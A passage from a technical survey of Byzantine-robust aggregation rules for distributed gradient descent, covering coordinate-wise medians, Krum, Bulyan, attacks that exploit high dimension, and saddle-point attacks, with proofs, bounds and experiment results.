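- The marginal median takes the ordinary median in each coordinate separately. This is the middle value or, if n is even, the average of the two middle values.
- Mean-around-median finds the median in each coordinate, selects the n − f values nearest to it, and averages them.

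In March 2018, Yin, Chen and colleagues analysed a closely related rule, the trimmed mean, in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*. It drops the b largest and b smallest values in each coordinate and averages the rest.

The gradients in the Krum example, where n = 7 and f = 2, are −5, −5, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4. Their marginal median is 0.9, and so is their geometric median, since the two coincide in one dimension. The five values nearest to 0.9 are the honest ones, so mean-around-median outputs their mean, 1.06. The trimmed mean with b = 2 removes both false values, but also 1.2 and 1.4, and outputs 0.9.

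Mean-around-median needs an estimate of f, as Krum does, but the marginal and geometric medians don't. All three rules are faster than Krum when there are many workers, because Krum's running time grows with n². The marginal median and mean-around-median take time proportional to nd on average, and an approximate geometric median takes only slightly longer. The coordinate-wise rules also suit systems that split the parameters among several servers, because each server can process its own coordinates alone. With Krum or the geometric median, the servers would have to exchange information about distances.

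### False numbers in every vector

The received gradients form a table with one row per worker and one column per coordinate. In the 2017 failure model, all the false numbers lie in at most f rows. The wider model, which includes the 2017 model as a special case, allows up to f false numbers in each column, and they may lie in different rows from one column to the next.

*Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* gives corruption in transit as the main reason for this change. In a follow-up paper from May 2018, Xie and colleagues cite a study of a wireless technology that let an attacker flip bits even in encrypted messages. The model also covers a hardware fault that changes one number in an otherwise correct gradient. A rule is dimensionally (α, f)-Byzantine resilient if it meets the two conditions of the 2017 definition under any corruption the model allows.

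No rule that outputs one of the received vectors can tolerate corruption spread across coordinates if there are at least as many coordinates as workers. To prove this, suppose the adversary replaces the first coordinate of V₁, the second coordinate of V₂, and so on. Each replacement has size M and the opposite sign to the same coordinate of the true gradient g. Each coordinate then has at most one false number across all the workers, but every vector contains one. Whichever vector Vᵢ the rule selects, its scalar product with g includes the term −M|gᵢ|. The other terms stay bounded on average, so for large enough M the expected step goes uphill. If gᵢ is zero, the output still has length of about M, which violates the condition on the moments. Krum outputs one of the received vectors, so it fails even with at most one false number per coordinate.

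Averaging several of the selected vectors doesn't help, and neither does the geometric median. Suppose three workers each compute (1, 1, 1), and the server receives (−100, 1, 1), (1, −100, 1) and (1, 1, −100). These points form an equilateral triangle, so their mean and geometric median are both at its centre. Every coordinate there is about −32.7, whereas the marginal median is (1, 1, 1).

Statisticians call such false numbers cellwise outliers. According to *Cellwise Outliers* (Hubert, Raymaekers and Rousseeuw, 2026), researchers discussed them as an open problem at ETH Zürich in the early 1980s. If each number is independently false with probability ε, a row of d numbers contains at least one false number with probability 1 − (1 − ε)ᵈ. For ε = 5%, this is 51% at d = 14 and 97% at d = 70. In the simulations of *Propagation of outliers in multivariate data* (2009), three standard robust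 estimators showed clear signs of breaking down under such contamination, while the coordinate-wise median hardly moved.

*Challenges of cellwise outliers* (Raymaekers and Rousseeuw, 2023) proves a limit on any rule whose output lies in a hyperplane whenever all the received vectors do. An adversary can move all n vectors into a remote hyperplane by changing one number in each, and the output then lies there too. If the changes are spread evenly over the d coordinates, about n/d of the n values in each coordinate are false, a share of 1/d. Once d is at least n, one false value per coordinate is enough. The limit applies to Krum, because its output is one of the received vectors. It also applies to the geometric median, because projecting a point onto the hyperplane brings it closer to every vector there.

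They illustrated this with 100 random points in four dimensions, replacing more and more of the values with 500. When a quarter of the values in each coordinate were false, every point had one false value and lay near the hyperplane where the four coordinates add up to 500. The geometric median should have been near zero but was 250 away, which is the distance from zero to that hyperplane. The coordinate-wise median does not have this limitation because it can lie outside a hyperplane that contains all the points. It breaks down only when half the values in some coordinate are false.

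*On Robust Mean Estimation under Coordinate-level Corruption* (Liu, Park and colleagues, 2020) studies an adversary who may change a share ρ of the values in each coordinate of Gaussian data. Every estimator then has a worst-case error of at least order ρ√d, measured in units of the noise. If the adversary must instead corrupt whole vectors, a share ε of them, the best possible error is of order ε and doesn't depend on the dimension. When the noise in different coordinates is independent, the coordinate-wise median moves by order ρ in each coordinate under the first kind of corruption. Its total error is therefore of order ρ√d, and no estimator can improve on that dependence on dimension.

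### The median proof and its factor

The proof for the marginal median is much shorter than Krum's. If fewer than half the values in a coordinate are false, the median lies between the lowest and highest honest values. When n is odd and the median is itself false, (n − 1)/2 values lie on each side of it. Fewer than (n − 1)/2 of the other values are false, so each side contains at least one honest value. A similar count works for even n.

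Its error is therefore at most the largest honest error in that coordinate. The proof then replaces the largest squared error with the sum of all n − f honest squared errors. Adding up the coordinates gives an expected squared error of at most (n − f)σ², so the expected output lies within √(n − f)·σ of the true gradient. The bound holds even if different workers send the false values in different coordinates, because the proof bounds each coordinate separately.

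A median that lies between honest values can still be far from their mean. With three honest workers and two Byzantine ones, the adversary can make the median equal the lowest honest value. Attacks from 2019 exploited this.

For the geometric median, suppose every honest vector lies within distance r of g, and let R be the distance from g to the median. The median is at least R − 2r further than g from each honest vector, and at most R closer than g to each Byzantine vector. Since the median minimises the sum of distances, (n − f)(R − 2r) cannot exceed fR, which gives R ≤ r · 2(n − f)/(n − 2f). Bounding the largest honest error by the sum, as before, adds the factor √(n − f).

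Mean-around-median averages the n − f values nearest to the median. All of them are at least as close to the median as the furthest honest value, because otherwise the rule would have selected the n − f honest values instead. The proof bounds the distance from the average to the median and from the median to the true gradient. Each use of the squared triangle inequality introduces a factor of 2, which leads to a total bound of 10(n − f)σ². Adding the distances before squaring would have given 9(n − f)σ².

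All three theorems have the same form as Krum's. The rule is resilient if η·σ < ‖g‖, and convergence then follows from the 2017 theorem, which requires the noise to vanish wherever the gradient does. The theorem for the geometric median covers only corruption of whole vectors.

| Rule | η² | η for n = 20, f = 6 | η for n = 100, f = 30 | Largest f for n = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum, as published in 2017 | see the 2017 formula | 14.4 | 59.3 | 8 |
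| Geometric median | (n − f) · (2(n − f)/(n − 2f))² | 13.1 | 29.3 | 9 |
| Marginal median | n − f | 3.7 | 8.4 | 9 |
| Mean-around-median | 10(n − f) | 11.8 | 26.5 | 9 |

### What the factors say about the rules

Each factor in the table gives only a sufficient condition, and its size depends on how loose the proof is, so the factors do not rank the rules. The factor for mean-around-median is about three times that for the marginal median because its proof starts from the median's bound and adds further inequalities. Yet mean-around-median did better than the median in the seven-gradient example and in most of the 2018 experiments.

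The bound is loosest where it replaces the largest of n − f errors with their sum. For 14 honest workers with Gaussian noise, the squared errors in a coordinate add up to 14 times the variance on average, while the largest is about 4.3 times the variance. Even the largest error overestimates how far the median moves. If all six false values lie far below the honest ones, the median of the 20 values is the midpoint between the fourth and fifth lowest honest values. On average, this is about 0.56 standard deviations below the true gradient, compared with the theorem's bound of 3.7.

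This step also explains why the factors grow with the number of workers, which would be odd behaviour for a median. In May 2018, Xie and colleagues avoided it in their analysis of the trimmed mean. They proved that the expected squared error is at most

2(b + 1)(n − f)/(n − b − f)² · σ²

when b is at least f. With b = f, the corresponding factor is 1.75 for 20 workers with 6 Byzantine and 1.65 for 100 with 30, so it no longer grows. The median of 20 values is itself a trimmed mean, with b = 9. The formula then gives a factor of 3.3, and for 100 workers it gives 4.0 instead of 8.4. The growth in the table therefore comes from the proofs and not from the rules.

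### The experiments of early 2018

The February paper tested the rules with 20 workers and repeated each experiment ten times. The tests trained a small network on MNIST for 500 rounds with batches of 32, and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 rounds with batches of 128. The Gaussian attack replaced 6 of the 20 vectors with random ones, as in the 2017 tests. The "omniscient" attack replaced 6 with the negative sum of the honest gradients, multiplied by 10²⁰. Two other attacks spread false values across the workers' vectors.

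| Attack | Krum | MultiKrum | Geometric median | Marginal median | Mean-around-median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | slowest | like averaging | like averaging | slightly slower | like averaging |
| Gaussian | slowest | slightly slower | as without attack | slightly slower | as without attack |
| Omniscient | slower, same final accuracy | small loss | bad solution | bad solution | as without attack |
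| Flipped bits | bad solution | bad solution | failed | withstood it | withstood it |
| Random corruption on one server | failed | failed | failed | withstood it | withstood it |

These are the results on MNIST; those on CIFAR-10 were similar.

Under the omniscient attack, both medians ended at bad solutions although only 30% of the workers were Byzantine. The paper's discussion mentions only that larger variance slowed the marginal median. In the May experiments of Xie and colleagues, the trimmed mean also converged to bad solutions under this attack.

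The shift computed above probably explains this. In each coordinate, all six false values lie on the side opposite to the honest sum, so they move the median by about 0.56 standard deviations in that direction. If b = 6, the trimmed mean discards the six false values and the six honest values at the other end. The remaining eight average about 0.65 standard deviations from the true value, which is further than the median moves. For the geometric median in high dimension, a similar estimate gives a shift of a little under half the noise. A shift of this size hardly matters while the gradient is long compared with the noise of one worker. Once the gradient is shorter than about half the noise, the steps can point uphill in every round. The theorem for the marginal median doesn't rule this out, because it requires a gradient 3.7 times as long as the noise.

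Mean-around-median was unharmed because the false values were so far from the median that the 14 values nearest to it were always the honest ones, so the rule computed the plain average of the honest gradients. False values closer to the median would have done more damage. If the two Byzantine workers in the seven-gradient example send 0.5 instead of −5, one of these values is among the five nearest to the median, and the output falls from 1.06 to 0.88.

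The bit-flip attack changed one of the 20 numbers in each of the first 1,000 coordinates. The MNIST network has 118,282 parameters, so this was about 0.04% of all the numbers the server received. But the corrupted numbers were spread across all 20 vectors, and Krum and MultiKrum got stuck at bad solutions at every value of f tested.

In the paper's random "gambler" attack, the parameters were split evenly among 20 servers. On one of them, the attacker multiplied each received number by −10²⁰ with probability 0.05%. That server held about 5,900 coordinates of the MNIST network, so a worker's gradient arrived unchanged only about 5% of the time. On average, 19 of the 20 vectors contained false numbers in every round, while Krum allows for at most 8. The marginal median would fail only if about ten false numbers fell in the same coordinate, which has a probability of about 10⁻²⁴ per round.

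Mean-around-median crashed under the random attack when the experimenters set f to 2. With that setting, the rule discards only two values per coordinate, so a third false number in the same coordinate gets into the average. Leaving aside gradients that are exactly zero, this happens about once in 1,200 rounds, or in roughly a third of 500-round runs. With f set to 8, the rule did not crash but did slightly worse than the marginal median.

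The paper recommended the marginal median for most applications because it is easy to implement, it doesn't require knowing f, and the omniscient attack would be hard to carry out in practice. The last reason was optimistic, since an attacker can estimate the honest gradients from a sample of the data.

### How accuracy depends on the amount of data

The bounds so far compare the output with the noise of a single worker, even if there are thousands of workers and none is Byzantine. Yin and colleagues asked how close a rule can come to the accuracy of an average. In their setting, each worker holds k examples, drawn once and used in every round, and the gradient that matters is that of the expected loss on new data. Leaving out dimension and logarithms, they bounded the error of the aggregated gradient as follows:

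- coordinate-wise median: (f/n)/√k + 1/√(nk) + 1/k
- trimmed mean: (f/n)/√k + 1/√(nk)

One worker's noise is of order 1/√k. The first term is the bias that Byzantine workers can cause, which is proportional to their share, and the second is the usual error of an average over all nk examples. Yin and colleagues proved that no algorithm can improve on these two terms for strongly convex losses, which curve upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction.

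The extra 1/k term arises because the median of a skewed distribution differs from its mean. Averaging over k examples makes the distribution of a worker's gradient more symmetric, so the difference shrinks as k grows. With 1,000 workers, 100 of them Byzantine, and 100 examples per worker, the three terms are 0.01, 0.003 and 0.01. With 10 examples per worker, they are 0.03, 0.01 and 0.1, so the 1/k term is the largest.

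The argument for the median counts values instead of bounding the worst one. In any coordinate, an honest worker's gradient is an average over k examples, so its distribution is nearly Gaussian. By the Berry–Esseen theorem, the probability of falling below a given value differs from the Gaussian probability by at most order 1/√k. The share observed among n workers fluctuates by a further 1/√n, and Byzantine workers can change it by at most order f/n. Together, these errors limit how far the median can move within the distribution. Multiplying by the distribution's width, of order 1/√k, converts that shift into a distance and gives the three terms.

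The trimmed mean's better rate requires every partial derivative to be sub-exponential, meaning that very large values are exponentially rare. This is a stronger assumption than the bounded skewness that the median requires. The server must also choose what share of the values to trim at each end, which has to be at least f/n.

For non-convex losses, let Δ be a bound on the error of the aggregated gradient that holds at all parameter values in a bounded region. If the region is large enough and the learning rate is 1/L, each round changes the loss from F(xₜ) to at most

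F(xₜ) − (‖∇F(xₜ)‖² − Δ²)/(2L).

The same argument as for exact gradients shows that, with high probability, training reaches a point whose gradient has length at most √2·Δ within 2L(F(x₀) − F*)/Δ² rounds, where F* is the lowest loss. Unlike the 2017 result, this theorem doesn't require the noise to vanish. However, the bound applies only to the point in the run with the smallest gradient, which can't be identified because the server doesn't have access to the true gradient. Reducing Δ requires more data or fewer Byzantine workers, not more rounds.

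Yin and colleagues tested both rules on MNIST with a subtler fault than sending enormous vectors. The Byzantine workers computed their gradients correctly, but from data in which they had replaced each label y with 9 − y.

| Model | Workers | Byzantine | Average, no fault | Average | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 40 | 2 | 88.0% | 76.8% | 87.2% | 86.9% |
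| Convolutional network | 10 | 1 | 94.3% | 77.3% | 87.4% | 90.7% |

The average lost 17 percentage points when one dataset out of ten was mislabelled. The median recovered most of this loss but still ended about 7 points below training without a fault.

### Where the dimension enters

The rates above leave out the number of parameters d, which matters a great deal for neural networks. If the noise in each coordinate has a fixed size, the bounds become, up to logarithms:

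| | Byzantine term | Averaging term | Skewness term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | √d · (f/n)/√k | d/√(nk) | √d/k |
| Trimmed mean | d · (f/n)/√k | d/√(nk) | none |
| Lower bound for any algorithm | (f/n)/√k | √d/√(nk) | none |

The Byzantine term is √d times the lower bound for the median and d times the lower bound for the trimmed mean. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that this dependence on dimension may not be optimal.

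The theorem for the median also requires the sum of f/n and √(dΛ/(n − f)) to be less than ½, where Λ is a logarithm that grows with the amount of data, the smoothness constants and the size of the region. The number of workers therefore has to exceed four times the number of parameters, usually by a wide margin. The logistic regression on MNIST has 7,850 parameters. Even with Λ = 11, a modest value for 60,000 images, the condition requires about 450,000 workers, more than seven for every image, while the experiment had 40. The condition can't realistically be met for a neural network, so the non-convex theorem for the median doesn't cover the models that motivated it. The theorem for the trimmed mean has no such condition, but its bound grows in proportion to d.

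Xie and colleagues criticised these bounds for growing with d even when the total noise is fixed, and presented their own bound for the trimmed mean as dimension-free. The comparison is not quite fair, because the two analyses make different assumptions about the data. Xie and colleagues assume that honest workers draw fresh data in every round, so they only need to bound the error at the current parameters. Yin and colleagues let workers reuse the same data, so the parameters come to depend on it and the bound must hold at all parameter values at once. This causes part of the bound's dependence on d. The dimension-free bound also contains σ, which grows like √d if every parameter adds the same amount of noise. The gradient norm below which the bound no longer guarantees progress then grows at the same rate.

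## 2018: convergence to useless models in high dimension, and Bulyan

The marginal median limits how far false values can move each parameter, but Krum limits only the distance between whole vectors. In high dimension, a vector at a modest distance from the others can still have a huge error in one parameter. El Mhamdi and colleagues used this weakness in an attack in 2018. Two of the three had helped invent Krum. They argued that training can converge as Krum's proof guarantees and still produce a useless model.

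### Converging to the wrong point

The loss 3x⁴ − 4x³ − 12x² + 32 from earlier has a good minimum at x = 2, a bad one at x = −1 and a hump between them at x = 0. Suppose that x is one parameter of a large model and equals 0.5, and that the gradient in the other parameters has length 100. The slope in x is −13.5, so an honest step moves x towards the good minimum. If the learning rate is 0.01 and the adversary gets the aggregation rule to output 60 in that coordinate instead, x jumps to −0.1. From there, honest gradient descent leads to the bad minimum without further interference from the adversary.

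The output in that round was 73.5 away from a true gradient of length 101. The 2017 criterion allows this, with an angle α of about 47 degrees, because the step still points downhill over all parameters together. The gradient then shrinks to zero, as the criterion guarantees, but the loss in x ends at 27 instead of 0. With a learning rate of 0.002, the same false value would have moved x only to 0.38, which is still on the side of the hump that leads to a loss of 0.

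### A large error inside a small distance

Euclidean distance depends only on the sum of squared differences over all coordinates, so a small disagreement in every coordinate can give the same distance as a large disagreement in just one.

Suppose a model has a million parameters, and the honest values in each coordinate scatter independently around the true one with standard deviation s. The squared distance between two honest gradients is then about 2,000,000s², so they lie about 1,414s apart. This distance hardly varies from pair to pair, and with Gaussian noise its standard deviation is only about s. The honest mean is closer to each honest gradient, at a distance of about 1,000s, so an adversary can take the mean and add 1,000s to a single coordinate. The squared distance to each honest gradient becomes 1,000,000s² + 1,000,000s², the same as between two honest gradients, even though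 an honest worker would practically never be off by even 10s in any coordinate.

With d parameters, the room for error in one coordinate, which El Mhamdi and colleagues call the adversary's leeway, is about √d·s. A single Byzantine worker has this much leeway against Krum. Several colluders have more, because identical false vectors lie at distance zero from each other. In the smallest group that Krum's theorem covers, n = 2f + 3, Krum scores each vector by its distances to f + 1 neighbours. For a false vector, f − 1 of these are copies of itself, so only two honest gradients add to its score. If the adversary shifts one coordinate by c, the false vector scores 2(ds² + c²), while an honest gradient scores about 2(f + 1)ds². Krum selects the false vector as long as c is less than √(fd)·s.

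The exhaustive rule that averages the set of n − f vectors with the smallest diameter leaves a leeway of √d·s, without the factor √f. El Mhamdi and colleagues also studied the medoid, the received vector with the smallest sum of distances to the others. Its leeway is of order f√d·s.

Measuring distance by the largest difference in any coordinate doesn't solve the problem. It prevents a large error in a single coordinate, but the adversary can still shift every coordinate a little. With a million coordinates and Gaussian noise, a shift of about 2s in each one goes undetected, and the combined shift has a Euclidean length of about 2,000s.

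### The attack on MNIST and CIFAR-10

El Mhamdi and colleagues tested the attack on a network with about 80,000 parameters for MNIST and one with a million for CIFAR-10. In every round under attack, all Byzantine workers sent the honest mean with one coordinate shifted as far as the rule allowed. The table also gives the largest possible shift of the output, in units of s, from the calculation above.

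| Data | Rule | Workers | Byzantine | Largest shift in one coordinate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Krum | 57 | 27 | about 1,500s | useless model |
| MNIST | Medoid | 57 | 27 | about 3,900s | useless model |
| MNIST | Smallest diameter | 11 | 5 | about 240s | recovered |
| CIFAR-10 | Krum | 39 | 18 | about 4,200s | accuracy down 33% |
| CIFAR-10 | Medoid | 39 | 18 | about 9,400s | useless model |
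| CIFAR-10 | Smallest diameter | 11 | 5 | about 830s | accuracy preserved |

On MNIST the attack stopped after 50 rounds, but with Krum and the medoid the model was still useless 950 rounds later. The smallest-diameter rule did better, but the comparison favours it. Its workers used batches of 256 images instead of 83 or 128, which makes s smaller. With 57 workers and f = 27, the rule would need more than five months per update, even if it checked a billion subsets per second.

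The results depended heavily on the learning rate. On CIFAR-10, all three rules ended with useless models when the initial rate was 0.5 instead of 0.1. In a milder test on MNIST, with 9 Byzantine workers out of 39, Krum and the medoid failed at an initial rate of 1. At 0.2 they withstood the attack but learned slowly.

Smoothness helps explain this, because a step with learning rate γ and output F changes an L-smooth loss by at most −γ⟨F, g⟩ + ½Lγ²‖F‖², where g is the true gradient. A large error in one coordinate may hardly change the first term but greatly increase the second. Cutting the learning rate to a fifth divides the first term by 5 and the second by 25. The falling learning rates in Krum's theorem eventually make the second term negligible, but the damage can happen long before then. In the MNIST runs with an initial rate of 1, the rate was still 0.91 after 1,000 rounds.

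The paper says that a single Byzantine worker can make training converge to a useless model under any known resilient rule. The geometric argument supports this for Krum, but the experiments don't test the single-worker case, since at least 23% of the workers were Byzantine in every attack.

### How Bulyan works

The same paper proposed a defence, Bulyan, named after Julian, count of Ceuta, a Byzantine general who betrayed the empire. Bulyan runs on top of another resilient rule, so Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, class it as a "meta-aggregation rule". With Krum as the base, each round goes as follows.

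1. The server runs Krum on the received vectors and moves the winner to a selection set.
2. It repeats this with the remaining vectors until the selection contains n − 2f of them.
3. In each coordinate, it finds the median of the selected values.
4. It averages the n − 4f selected values nearest to that median, and this average is the output in that coordinate.

The last two steps resemble mean-around-median, but they discard more values. Bulyan requires n ≥ 4f + 3, so that the selection contains at least 2f + 3 vectors, of which at most f are false.

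In the test with 39 workers and f = 9, Bulyan selects 21 vectors and averages three values per coordinate. If all nine false vectors are selected and share the same enormous value in one coordinate, the other 12 values there are honest. The median is then the second highest honest value, and the three values nearest to it are honest too. With Gaussian noise, the output is about one s too high. Krum's output could be off by about 1,300s on CIFAR-10 with the same numbers of workers. In the experiments, Bulyan matched the average of the honest gradients on both datasets, including at a learning rate of 1, where Krum had failed on MNIST.

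El Mhamdi and colleagues also intend the requirement n ≥ 4f + 3 to leave Krum at least 2f + 3 vectors every time it runs. Their count is slightly off, because only 2f + 1 vectors remain at the last of the n − 2f selections. A later version of Bulyan, in *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning in High Dimension* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2019), fixes this by selecting n − 2f − 2 vectors. When n is exactly 4f + 3, that version keeps only one value per coordinate.

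### What the 1/√d bound measures

El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that, in any coordinate, the expected difference between Bulyan's output and any honest worker's gradient is of order σ/√d. If every coordinate has the same standard deviation s, then σ equals √d·s and the bound is a constant times s. Bulyan's output in each coordinate therefore differs from honest values by at most roughly as much as honest values differ from each other.

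The bound shrinks as d grows only if σ stays fixed, which requires each coordinate to become less noisy. Bulyan reduces a lone Byzantine worker's leeway from √d·s to about s, an improvement by a factor of √d, or 1,000 for a million parameters. The figures in the paper's abstract, at least √d for earlier rules and 1/√d for Bulyan, differ by a factor of d only because the first is in units of s and the second in units of σ.

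The proof gets the 1/√d by dividing the noise evenly among the coordinates. If honest workers disagree mostly in a few coordinates, the leeway in those coordinates is larger. The proof also assumes that every value Bulyan averages lies between two honest ones, which isn't always true. With n = 7 and f = 1, suppose the five selected values are −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.3 and 0.4, and −0.2 is false. The median is 0 and the three nearest values are 0, −0.1 and −0.2, so Bulyan averages a false value with no honest value below it. The bound still holds with a larger constant, because Bulyan discards 2f values that are at least as far from the median as any it keeps, and at least one of these must be honest.

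The marginal median satisfies the same kind of bound for any f below n/2. El Mhamdi and colleagues did not compare Bulyan with it.

Bulyan has the same convergence guarantee as Krum, that the gradient goes to zero. The proof has a gap because it treats Bulyan's output as an average of whole vectors selected by Krum, whereas Bulyan can use different workers' values in different coordinates. The output can therefore be further from the true gradient than any selected vector. For example, five selected vectors could have the errors (1, 1, 1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 1, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1, 1, 1), (1, 0, 0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 0, 0, 1). Each error has length 1.73, but the output's error is (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), with length 2.24.

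Guerraoui and colleagues use the same constant for Bulyan as for Krum when comparing noise with the gradient. For 39 workers and f = 9, that constant would require the noise to be less than about 5.5% of the gradient's length. In their 2019 paper, El-Mhamdi and colleagues accept that the guarantee lapses close to convergence, where the gradient is small, and recommend stopping training once test accuracy starts to fall.

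### The cost in workers, time and batch size

Bulyan needs 39 workers to tolerate nine Byzantine ones, while Krum needs 21. *SpectralKrum* (2025) notes that small groups may not meet Bulyan's requirement. With Bulyan, for example, a group of ten can tolerate only one Byzantine worker.

Bulyan's running time is of order n²d, like Krum's, because the server can compute the distances once and reuse them for every selection. *AGGREGATHOR* (Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2019) reports training times on a real cluster. The researchers trained a network with 1.75 million parameters on CIFAR-10, using one server and 19 workers, the minimum for Bulyan with f = 4. No worker was Byzantine. Ordinary averaging in TensorFlow reached half of its final accuracy in 3 minutes 9 seconds. MultiKrum took 19% longer and Bulyan 43% longer, or about 4 minutes 30 seconds. Part of the slowdown came from the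 researchers' own software, which was 7% slower than TensorFlow even with plain averaging.

Aggregation took 52% of the running time with Bulyan, 27% with MultiKrum and 35% with the marginal median. The share falls for models whose gradients take longer to compute, and Bulyan scaled better with the number of workers on ResNet-50, a much larger network. The experiments also included Draco, in which several workers compute the same gradients so that the server can compare them. Draco needs only 2f + 1 workers, but it processed gradients at least ten times more slowly than the other systems.

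Small batches also widen the gap between these rules and averaging. With 39 honest workers and f set to 9, El Mhamdi and colleagues found that Bulyan needed batches of about 24 images on MNIST and 36 on CIFAR-10 to come close to averaging's accuracy after a fixed number of rounds. The marginal median was more sensitive to batch size in the AggregaThor tests, where it matched averaging round for round with batches of 250 but never reached the same accuracy with batches of 20. The median's error on skewed data, which is largest with small batches, is a likelier cause than the one Damaskinos and colleagues suggest, which is that the median uses only one gradient. The median of many Gaussian values is much less noisy than a single value.

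A variant called Multi-Bulyan is meant to recover some speed by averaging the outputs of MultiKrum instead of single vectors. In the 2019 tests by El-Mhamdi and colleagues, with 11 honest workers on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, it was almost as accurate as averaging. The paper applies Bulyan's coordinate bound to this variant, but the 2018 argument for the bound doesn't carry over directly, because it relies on most of the values in each coordinate coming from honest workers alone, and a MultiKrum average can contain false vectors.

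Both 2019 papers suggest that MultiKrum alone is enough against attackers with no more computing power than the server. They estimate that finding the most harmful acceptable vector takes about nd/ε operations, where ε is the required precision. For n = 100 workers, d = 10⁹ parameters and ε = 10⁻⁹, this is 10²⁰ operations per round. But the attacker doesn't need that precision. A precision of 1% reduces the estimate to 10¹³ operations, and the attacker can use a shift slightly below √d·s without searching.

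### A narrower leeway in the same landscape

Bulyan does not remove the problem of bad minima. The 2019 paper by El-Mhamdi and colleagues introduces "strong Byzantine resilience" as convergence that does not lead to bad optima, but its formal definition requires only ordinary convergence and an output close to some honest gradient in every coordinate. Neither condition limits the loss of the final model.

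A small error can still decide which minimum training reaches. In the earlier example, the slope at x = 0.05, just on the good side of the hump, is only −1.2. If s is 5 and the adversary shifts the output by half of s, or 2.5, in every round, the steps point over the hump towards the bad minimum. Bulyan makes it much harder to throw x over the hump from far away, but it can't prevent this slow push where the slope is small compared with the noise.

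Small shifts also add up across coordinates. A shift of s in each of a million coordinates has a total length of 1,000s, as much as the single large error that Bulyan blocks. *A Little Is Enough* (2019) used small coordinated shifts to get past both Krum and Bulyan. Checking each coordinate separately misses such a shift, even though it is as conspicuous along the diagonal, the direction in which all coordinates increase equally, as the single large error is in its own coordinate. Along the diagonal, the shift is 1,000s, while independent honest noise with a standard deviation of s in each coordinate has a standard deviation of only s.

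Detecting such errors requires looking at the spread of the gradients in every direction. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates*, do this with filtering, which finds the direction in which the gradients vary most and removes or down-weights the outliers along it. For strongly convex losses, this removes a factor of √d from the error caused by Byzantine workers, compared with the marginal median and the trimmed mean. The version they analyse takes time proportional to d³, which is too slow for a neural network, but they point to faster algorithms that take time roughly proportional to nd.

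## 2018 to 2021: fake minima near saddle points

The proofs for Krum, the marginal median and Bulyan show that training reaches a point where the gradient is small, but the gradient is also small near a saddle point. Byzantine workers can still introduce some error into the aggregated gradient, and Yin, Chen and colleagues (2019) showed in *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* that this error can be enough to keep training at a saddle point.

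### The attack on ½(x² − y²)

The loss Q(x, y) = ½(x² − y²) has a saddle at the origin and gradient (x, −y). Suppose the aggregation rule guarantees only that its output lies within Δ of the true gradient. In the disc of radius Δ around the origin, the true gradient has length Δ or less, so Byzantine workers can make the output zero, and the parameters stop moving.

The attackers need to cancel only the y-component of the gradient. If |y| ≤ Δ, they can change (x, −y) to (x, 0), an error of |y|. Training still descends along x, but y stays fixed. Suppose Δ = 0.1, the learning rate is 0.1 and training starts at (1, 0.05). Without an attack, y grows by 10% per step and passes 1 after 32 steps, so the run leaves the saddle. Under attack, x shrinks towards zero, y stays at 0.05, and the gradient's norm approaches 0.05. This satisfies any guarantee that the gradient's norm will be at most Δ, even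 though the loss curves downward along y as strongly as it did at the start.

In the narrower strip where |y| ≤ Δ/2, the adversary can flip the sign of the gradient's y-component and make the output (x, y), which is the gradient of ½(x² + y²), a bowl with its minimum at the origin. A server that receives only aggregated gradients from this strip can't distinguish the saddle from a real minimum, which is why Yin and colleagues call such points fake local minima.

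The quadratic loss has no minimum, so they illustrate the damage with Q(w) = (w² − 1)²/4, which is zero at w = ±1 and has a local maximum of ¼ at w = 0. With Δ = 0.1, the adversary can freeze any run that comes within 0.1 of that maximum, at a loss of at least 0.245. On the convex loss (w − 1)², the same error can hold a run no farther than 0.05 from the minimum, at a loss of at most 0.0025.

### Why random perturbation is not enough

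With exact gradients, the small random perturbation of Jin and colleagues solves the problem, because y is then almost certainly not zero and grows exponentially. When the output can be off by Δ, the perturbation must throw the parameters clear of the strip that the adversary controls. Let the loss be ½(x² − λy²), so that λ measures the downward curvature. The slope along y is −λy, and the adversary can cancel it wherever |y| ≤ Δ/λ. Suppose the server moves the parameters from the saddle to a random point in a disc of radius r. If r is at most Δ/λ, they never escape. For a larger r, write s = Δ/(λr). Yin and colleagues calculate that the adversary can trap the run with probability

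(2/π) · (arcsin s + s√(1 − s²)).

This is 61% if the disc is twice as wide as the strip and 13% if it is ten times as wide. Choosing points only from the edge of the disc lowers these figures to 33% and 6%, but a larger disc never brings them to zero.

The strip is wider where the curvature is weaker. It is also harder to escape in high dimensions, because a random point in a d-dimensional ball of radius r typically lies only about r/√d from the centre along any given direction. With a million parameters, λ = 1 and Δ = 0.1, the radius would have to be about 100, and a jump that large could easily land somewhere with a much higher loss.

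Checking whether training has escaped a saddle point is also harder. The perturbed gradient descent of Jin and colleagues tests whether the loss has fallen, but a server without trustworthy data can't measure the loss reliably.

### ByzantinePGD

Yin and colleagues separate their optimisation method, Byzantine Perturbed Gradient Descent (ByzantinePGD), from the aggregation rule. They assume only that the rule is a Δ-inexact gradient oracle, meaning that at every point its output lies within Δ of the gradient of the expected loss on new data. The adversary can choose any output within that distance, using all the workers' data and everything that happened in earlier rounds. ByzantinePGD relies on the adversary being unable to predict the server's random numbers.

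1. The server takes steps against the aggregated gradient, with learning rate 1/L, as long as that gradient is longer than 3Δ. The true gradient is then longer than 2Δ, so each step lowers the loss by at least 3Δ²/(2L).
2. Once the aggregated gradient has length 3Δ or less, the server stores the current point and jumps to a random point within distance r of it.
3. From there it takes a limited number of ordinary steps, still using the robust rule. If the parameters move a distance R from where they landed, the server concludes that the stored point was a saddle and continues from the new position.
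4. If they don't move that far, the server returns to the stored point and tries another random jump. After a fixed number of failed attempts, it outputs the stored point.

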